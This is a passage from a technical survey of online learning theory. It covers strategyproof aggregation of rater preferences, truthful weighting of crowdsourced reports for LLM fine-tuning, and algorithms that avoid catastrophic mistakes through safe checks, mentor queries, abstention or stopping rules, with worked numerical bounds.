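A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, every strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. In the first case, the method might follow one of ten raters, who values option A at 1 and option B at just under 1. If the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1, the method chooses A and achieves an average value of 0.1, when B would have given almost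 1. In the second case, both options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

To limit the influence of dishonest raters, the learner estimates each rater's weights and takes the median for each feature separately. If three raters give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5 and the mean is about 0.53. If the third rater claims a weight of 3 instead, the mean rises to about 1.23 but the median stays at 0.5. The learner also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that performs best in the worst case over all plausible weights.

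This avoids the impossibility result only if we also assume that the learner can adjust each feature independently. The learner then needs to know only whether each feature is good or bad overall, and a rater can't influence the conclusion about one feature by lying about another. The example with two answers violates this assumption because no available answer has ¾ of the first feature and ½ of the second.

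Under this assumption, a rater can gain at most about √(d/n) by misreporting, and the policy falls short of the best average by about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Both bounds leave out constants and logarithms and assume that each rater's comparisons cover the possible policies well. The first term comes from the difference between a median and a mean, so more comparisons don't reduce it. With ten features and 100 raters, it is about 0.32. The second term falls to the same level only when each rater has made a million comparisons. The method therefore needs many raters and many comparisons from each.

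### Paying for accuracy with influence

A platform can reward raters for accuracy when it can later check their answers against the correct ones. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later receives data from sensors in the road. In each round, N workers report probabilities. The platform assigns each worker a weight and trains its language model on the weighted average of the reports. Workers want as much total weight as possible, because weight brings influence or pay. Unlike the raters in the previous model, they don't otherwise care what the language model learns.

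Common methods give these workers reasons to lie. If the platform estimates accuracy by agreement with the majority, workers do best by reporting what they expect the majority to report. Hedge compares reports with the truth, but it also encourages exaggeration. If Hedge multiplies a worker's weight by exp(−η × squared error) with η = 1, a worker who believes the road is congested with probability 0.7 maximises their expected weight for the next round by reporting a probability of about 0.81.

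Hao and Duan multiply the weight by 1 − α × squared error instead, where α is a small step size. A worker's expected squared error is lowest when they report what they believe. Since the new weight falls linearly with the error, honesty also gives the highest expected weight. Regret against the most accurate worker is at most 3√(T ln N / 2), which for N = 50 workers and T = 10,000 rounds is about 420, or 0.042 per round. The argument assumes workers care about their own weight, not their share of the total.

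The median works badly in Hao and Duan's setting, where the platform needs to find out which workers are right. If one worker is always right and most of the others are often wrong, a platform that follows the median keeps ignoring the best worker, and its regret grows linearly. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median for a different purpose, to find a compromise between tastes that all count equally.

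A second version of the scheme queries only one worker per round, chosen with probability proportional to the worker's weight, and also has regret of order √T. Under EXP3, workers would again have a reason to exaggerate. In simulations with five workers, the first version gave the most accurate worker over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. The second took 2,500 rounds to choose that worker nearly 80% of the time.

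In the first version, saboteurs who don't care about their weight can still send false reports, but they can't falsify anyone's measured error, because the platform gets the truth from another source. The regret bound against the best honest worker therefore still holds. If the later check is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report differs from their honest one by at most ε, and the average regret per round rises by at most 2ε.

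## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

Regret of √T over a million rounds allows 1,000 mistakes that each add 1 to the regret. That is a good result if each mistake is an unhelpful answer, but not if it is a car crash. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event that we would not accept even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Honest feedback can't prevent such a crash, because the learner receives it only afterward.

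### Why low regret does not prevent ruin

The bounds so far assume that losses lie between 0 and 1. If the largest loss is D, we can divide all losses by D, apply the bound, and multiply the result by D. EXP3's expected regret is then at most D√(2KT ln K). With ten actions and D = 1,000,000, the bound on average regret per round falls below 1 only after about 46 trillion rounds.

Learning by trial and error includes trying ruinous actions. EXP3 starts by giving every action the same probability, so if one of ten actions is ruinous, the learner has a 10% chance of ruin in the first round. A more careful algorithm wouldn't help if nothing distinguishes the actions in advance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other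 to low rewards forever, and the learner can only guess which.

Once the learner is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so ordinary regret does not measure the damage. The same is true with the user who permanently punishes a bad first action.

The learner therefore needs some information about danger that doesn't come from experiencing it. It might have a safe way to test actions and a rough idea of where the risks are, or it might have a mentor to ask.

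### Checking risky actions before they count

In a model based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, the learner can test actions safely. Suppose an assistant runs commands on a company's server, and the wrong command could destroy all the data. In each round, the assistant chooses one of K actions and then decides at random whether the round is checked or live. In a checked round, the command runs in a simulation or a person reviews it. The assistant learns how well the action would have done and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, but the work doesn't count. In a live round, the action takes effect, and the assistant observes nothing.

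In each round, the adversary sets every action's ordinary loss ℓₜ(a), between 0 and 1, and its probability qₜ(a) of causing a catastrophe. The adversary knows the assistant's probability of choosing each action, but not which action the assistant will draw. If a catastrophe does damage D, which might be 10²⁰, the expected loss of action a in a live round is ℓₜ(a) + D·qₜ(a). A checked round has a loss of 1, the same as the worst ordinary result.

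The learner runs EXP3 on a capped loss, which counts at most z for the expected damage:

cₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a) + min(D·qₜ(a), z).

The cap alone would be dangerous, because the learner would treat a serious risk and an enormous one alike. To prevent this, the learner checks riskier actions more often. The ideal probability of a check is

vₜ(a) = min(D·qₜ(a)/z, 1),

so an action never goes live if its expected damage is z or more. The learner doesn't know qₜ(a), but it has an estimate uₜ(a) that is never below vₜ(a). Each round has three steps:

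1. EXP3 draws an action aₜ.
2. The learner checks it with probability bₜ, which is the larger of uₜ(aₜ) and a small minimum γ, up to a limit of 1.
3. After a check, the learner passes cₜ(aₜ)/bₜ to EXP3 as the loss. After a live round, it passes 0.

Dividing by bₜ is importance weighting again, so the losses that EXP3 receives are correct on average.

### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

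Once the learner has drawn aₜ, its expected loss in the round is

bₜ + (1 − bₜ)(ℓₜ(aₜ) + D·qₜ(aₜ)).

If the expected damage is z or more, bₜ is 1 and the second term disappears. If it is less than z, the cap makes no difference. Either way, the second term equals (1 − bₜ)cₜ(aₜ), so the expected loss is at most cₜ(aₜ) + bₜ. A fixed action that is always live loses at least its capped loss. It follows that

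expected regret ≤ R + expected number of checks,

where R is a bound on EXP3's expected regret on the capped losses.

The losses passed to EXP3 lie between 0 and (1 + z)/γ. Scaling EXP3's bound to this range gives

R = ((1 + z)/γ) · √(2KT ln K).

To limit the number of checks, assume that some action never risks a catastrophe. Its capped loss is at most 1 per round, so the learner's total capped loss is at most T + R on average. Since cₜ(aₜ) is at least z·vₜ(aₜ), the ideal checking probabilities add up to at most (T + R)/z. If the learner's estimates add up to at most G times the ideal ones, then

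expected number of checks ≤ γT + G(T + R)/z.

A higher cap z reduces the number of checks but makes the capped losses harder to learn from. A higher γ makes the estimates less variable but adds checks. With z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6), R is of order T^(1/3) · √T = T^(5/6), and γT and T/z both equal T^(5/6). For fixed K and G, the regret and the number of checks are therefore both of order T^(5/6), and neither bound contains D.

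With two actions, a million rounds and G = 1, z is 10 and γ is 0.1. The learner checks at most about 218,000 rounds on average, and its regret is at most about 401,000, or 0.40 per round. With a trillion rounds, the regret bound falls to 0.037 per round. These guarantees are weak for ordinary losses, but they imply that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Over a million rounds, the safe action loses at most a million, so the learner loses at most about 1.4 million on average. If D is 10²⁰, the expected number of live catastrophes is at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

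The exponent 5/6 may not be the best possible. The derivation above uses only the range of the estimates, not their variance. Checking also resembles the spam filter's option of incurring a large loss to ask the user, and the best rate there was T^(2/3).

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Some action is safe in every round. Many systems can simply do nothing, but a car in traffic may not have a safe option.
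- The risk estimates never understate the ideal probability of a check, and their total is at most G times too high. An estimate of 1 for every action is never too low, but it makes the learner check every round.
- Checks are harmless, and they reveal the probability of a catastrophe, not just whether one happened.

The estimates are the hardest part to obtain. Ordinary testing can't replace them, because n tests without a catastrophe show only that the probability of one is probably below about 3/n. If D is 10²⁰, the learner would need about 3 × 10²⁰ such tests to show that the expected damage is below 1. If the estimates wrongly rate an action as safe, the learner in the example lets it go live 90% of the time.

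### Learning only from a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) let the learner ask a mentor for help instead of relying on risk estimates or harmless tests. The mentor could be a doctor supervising an automated diagnosis system. In each round the learner sees an input x, a list of d numbers, and either chooses an action or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take, and the learner takes it.

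The payoff μₜ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. An adversary chooses the inputs and the payoff functions and may react to everything the learner has done. The learner never sees a payoff, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The learner's only feedback is the mentor's replies.

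The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, which can be very low even when their average is close to 1. If each action is safe with probability 0.999, the average payoff is only 0.001 below perfect, but the probability of getting through 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore measure regret on the logarithm of the product. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

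regret = log Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − log Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, aₜ).

If the regret is 0.1, the learner is e^(−0.1) times, or about 90%, as likely to avoid catastrophe as the mentor would be on the same inputs. The paper also bounds the difference between the mentor's and the learner's total payoffs, which is nearly the same as this regret when all payoffs are close to 1.

The aim is subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret, not just the average, goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The comparison is between separate runs of different lengths. Regret can't fall during a single run if the mentor always takes the safest action, but a learner that knows it will face a billion rounds can be more careful from the start than one that will face a million, and so end with a lower total. The learner must also become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks for help has to go to zero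 as T grows.

### Local generalization

The mentor can't answer for every possible input, so the learner has to apply old answers to new cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalization, which means that for some constant λ and all inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If the learner faces x but does what the mentor would do for x′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most λ times that distance.

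Suppose the mentor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, and λ is 0.1 per millimetre. Ignoring a 3.1 mm spot then adds at most 0.01 to the risk. If the danger rises sharply above 3 mm, local generalization fails when distance depends only on size, and the inputs would have to be encoded so that the two spots are far apart. The learner doesn't need to know λ or the encoding, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from the nearest relevant old one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

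### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if a learner asks at most Q questions on average, its worst-case regret is at least of order λ√(T/(Q + 1)). This bound grows without limit whenever Q is sublinear in T. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the learner's probability of causing one approaches 1.

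The adversary does very little in the proof, since the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs never change. The proof divides this interval into f equal sections and flips a fair coin for each to decide which of two actions is completely safe there. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows, reaching a λ/(2f) probability of catastrophe. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the completely safe action can switch from one section to the next, and the mentor's answers in one section give no information about the others.

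If f is much larger than Q, the learner never asks about most sections and is wrong in about half of the rounds. Each wrong action has an average risk of λ/(4f), so the total is about

(T/2) · λ/(4f) = λT/(8f).

With T sections, the risk of each wrong action is so small that the total risk is only λ/8. With Q sections, the learner can ask about all of them. Using f = √(QT) sections avoids both problems and gives a total risk of (λ/8)√(T/Q).

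For example, suppose λ is 1 and the learner asks 100 questions in a million rounds. There are 10,000 sections, and the questions cover at most 1% of them. The learner takes about 500,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

This mentor is unlearnable because any combination of safe actions is possible. With f sections there are 2^f possible policies, and knowing the policy in one section doesn't narrow down the rest.

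### Acting in familiar cases and asking in unfamiliar ones

The problem becomes easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if no mistake were catastrophic. For two actions and adversarial inputs, this means a class with finite Littlestone dimension L, which measures how hard the class is to learn under full feedback. The learner then starts with a list of N policies that covers every way the class could behave on T inputs, where ln N is at most L ln(eT/L).

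In each round, the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell does the following:

1. Hedge draws a policy from the list, and this policy proposes an action.
2. With probability p, the learner asks the mentor, follows the reply, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. The learner looks through its stored cases for an input within distance r of the current one where the mentor took the proposed action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, follows the reply and stores the new case.
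4. If it found such a case and didn't ask in step 2, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of wrong proposals, and the stored cases limit the harm from each. Whenever the learner acts on its own, the proposed action was the mentor's choice for some input at most r away. By local generalization, the action is at most λr riskier than the mentor's choice. The expected number of wrong proposals is at most ln N/p², a bound that Plaut, Zhu and Russell take from earlier work on Hedge with limited feedback. The total extra risk is therefore at most

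λr · (ln N)/p².

The random questions in step 2 add up to about pT. In step 3, some questions come from wrong proposals, whose number is already limited. When the proposal was right, the stored cases with the same mentor action must all be more than r apart, so only a limited number fit into the space of inputs. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, there are at most about 1/r such cases for each action.

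With one-dimensional inputs, the algorithm uses r = T^(−2/3) and p = T^(−1/6). For λ = 1, L = 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, the bounds are:

| | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Probability p of a random question | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Wrong proposals | 1,480 | 21,700 |
| Total extra risk | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| Share of rounds with a question | 12% | 3.4% |

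The learner makes more wrong proposals in the longer run, but each does so much less harm that the total risk is lower. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner has at least an 86% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds and at least a 98% chance over a billion.

When each input consists of d numbers, the regret is of order λL·T^(−1/(2d+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls only as T^(−1/(4d+2)). With ten numbers and a billion rounds, this share is still about 61%, ignoring constants, because the learner needs examples from all over a ten-dimensional space. The algorithm is also slow because it keeps a weight for each of the N policies.

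Requiring a finite Littlestone dimension excludes some simple mentors, such as one who treats every spot above an unknown size. This is the same problem as the spam filter's unknown cutoff. If the adversary can choose only a probability distribution for each input, and can't concentrate it on a tiny region, the guarantee requires only a finite VC dimension and so still holds for such classes. It is not known whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when the adversary picks the exact inputs.

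### When actions change what comes next

In the mentor model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. A learner usually also has to do something useful, and its actions may affect which situations it faces later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the guarantee to this case, where each action leads to a new state, some moves are irreversible, and the learner is never reset. Regret compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point along the mentor's own path. A learner that ends up in Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven therefore has a regret of almost T, which correctly reflects a loss that ordinary regret misses.

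The same algorithm works unchanged. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe at once. One such definition counts any move into a state from which the mentor would do worse as a catastrophe. If the learner's total extra risk is at most ρ under all these definitions, its expected reward is at most (T + 1)ρ below the mentor's. Subconstant regret in avoiding catastrophe therefore implies sublinear regret in reward.

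Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also show that almost any full-feedback learner can replace Hedge in making the proposals if it updates only after random questions. For example, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most L mistakes under full feedback. If it notices each mistake with probability p, it makes at most L/p mistakes on average, as with the spam filter that delivers some blocked mail at random. With their choice of p and r, the regret in reward and the number of questions are both of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), up to logarithms and other factors. For d = 1 this is T^(3/4).

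### What the learner has to trust

In the model with checked rounds, the learner relies on its risk estimates and the results of its checks, and the adversary can choose everything else. The guarantee is relative to the best fixed action. Since one action is known to be safe, the learner is also safe in absolute terms.

In the model with a mentor, the adversary can choose the inputs and payoffs freely, within the limits of local generalization. It can't mislead the learner with false payoffs, because the learner never sees them. The learner relies entirely on the mentor, who may perform poorly but must follow a fixed policy and report it truthfully. The learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner may too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost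 always safe, and that applications without one should perhaps be avoided.

In some cases a learner can do better than its mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the learner's long-run reward approaches the optimum if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

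In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor. Their learner can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an enormous loss, and the learner sees the result only if it doesn't abstain. The policy is known to be good for one typical input, and its reward changes by at most λ per unit of distance, so the distance from the typical input limits how bad a mistake can be.

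The learner abstains on every input farther away than ln T. It divides the nearer inputs into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful there. If each input has d numbers, the learner's regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus T times the probability that an input is farther away than ln T. A learner that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. If all inputs are at distance T, no learner can have sublinear regret, because following the policy even once might lose about λT. The regret bound also requires the inputs to be independent random draws, so it doesn't cover an adversary who chooses them.

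Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that can't ask questions. It has recordings of the situations an expert faced in two environments, but of the expert's actions in only the first. It keeps all the policies that agree with the recorded actions, follows one of them in the second environment, and stops as soon as any of a small set of the others would act differently. For example, a car trained on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard.

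A few such validators are enough, however many policies remain. Suppose the learner draws k validators at random from the same distribution as a rival policy, which might be the expert's. By symmetry, the probability that the rival is the first of these k + 1 policies to disagree with the learner's own is at most 1/(k + 1). With 99 validators, the learner fails to stop in time in at most 1% of cases, on average. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to extend this to every possible rival at once.

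| Model | What the learner trusts | What may be adversarial | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked rounds | Risk estimates, checks and a safe action | Quality and risk of actions | Sublinear regret and few checks |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | The mentor's replies and distances between inputs | Inputs and payoffs | Total regret against the mentor goes to zero |
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstaining, and distances between inputs | The reward function, within limits | Sublinear regret |
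| Goel and colleagues | The expert's recorded behaviour | How the new environment responds to actions | Low regret before stopping |

Goel and colleagues also allow the expert to differ somewhat from every policy in the learner's class, or to behave differently in the two environments. Their guarantees weaken gradually as the difference grows. These guarantees cover an imperfect expert, but not one who sets out to deceive.

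A mentor who lies could cause the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell to do great harm. The limit of λr on the harm from a wrong proposal holds only if the stored replies are true. If the mentor falsely says a dangerous spot is harmless, the learner stores that answer and may rely on it for every similar spot. Hedge still limits how often the learner proposes the wrong action, but each mistake could now be catastrophic.

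Even in problems without irreversible losses, a deceptive expert can be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested this in simulations of learners that use Thompson sampling. The expert's data showed the truly best action with some probability and otherwise came from the action that would be best in a false world. When little of the data was truthful, the learners came to believe in the false world, and their regret was higher than without expert data. An expert whose data came equally from all actions didn't cause this harm, but in the worst case it didn't help either.
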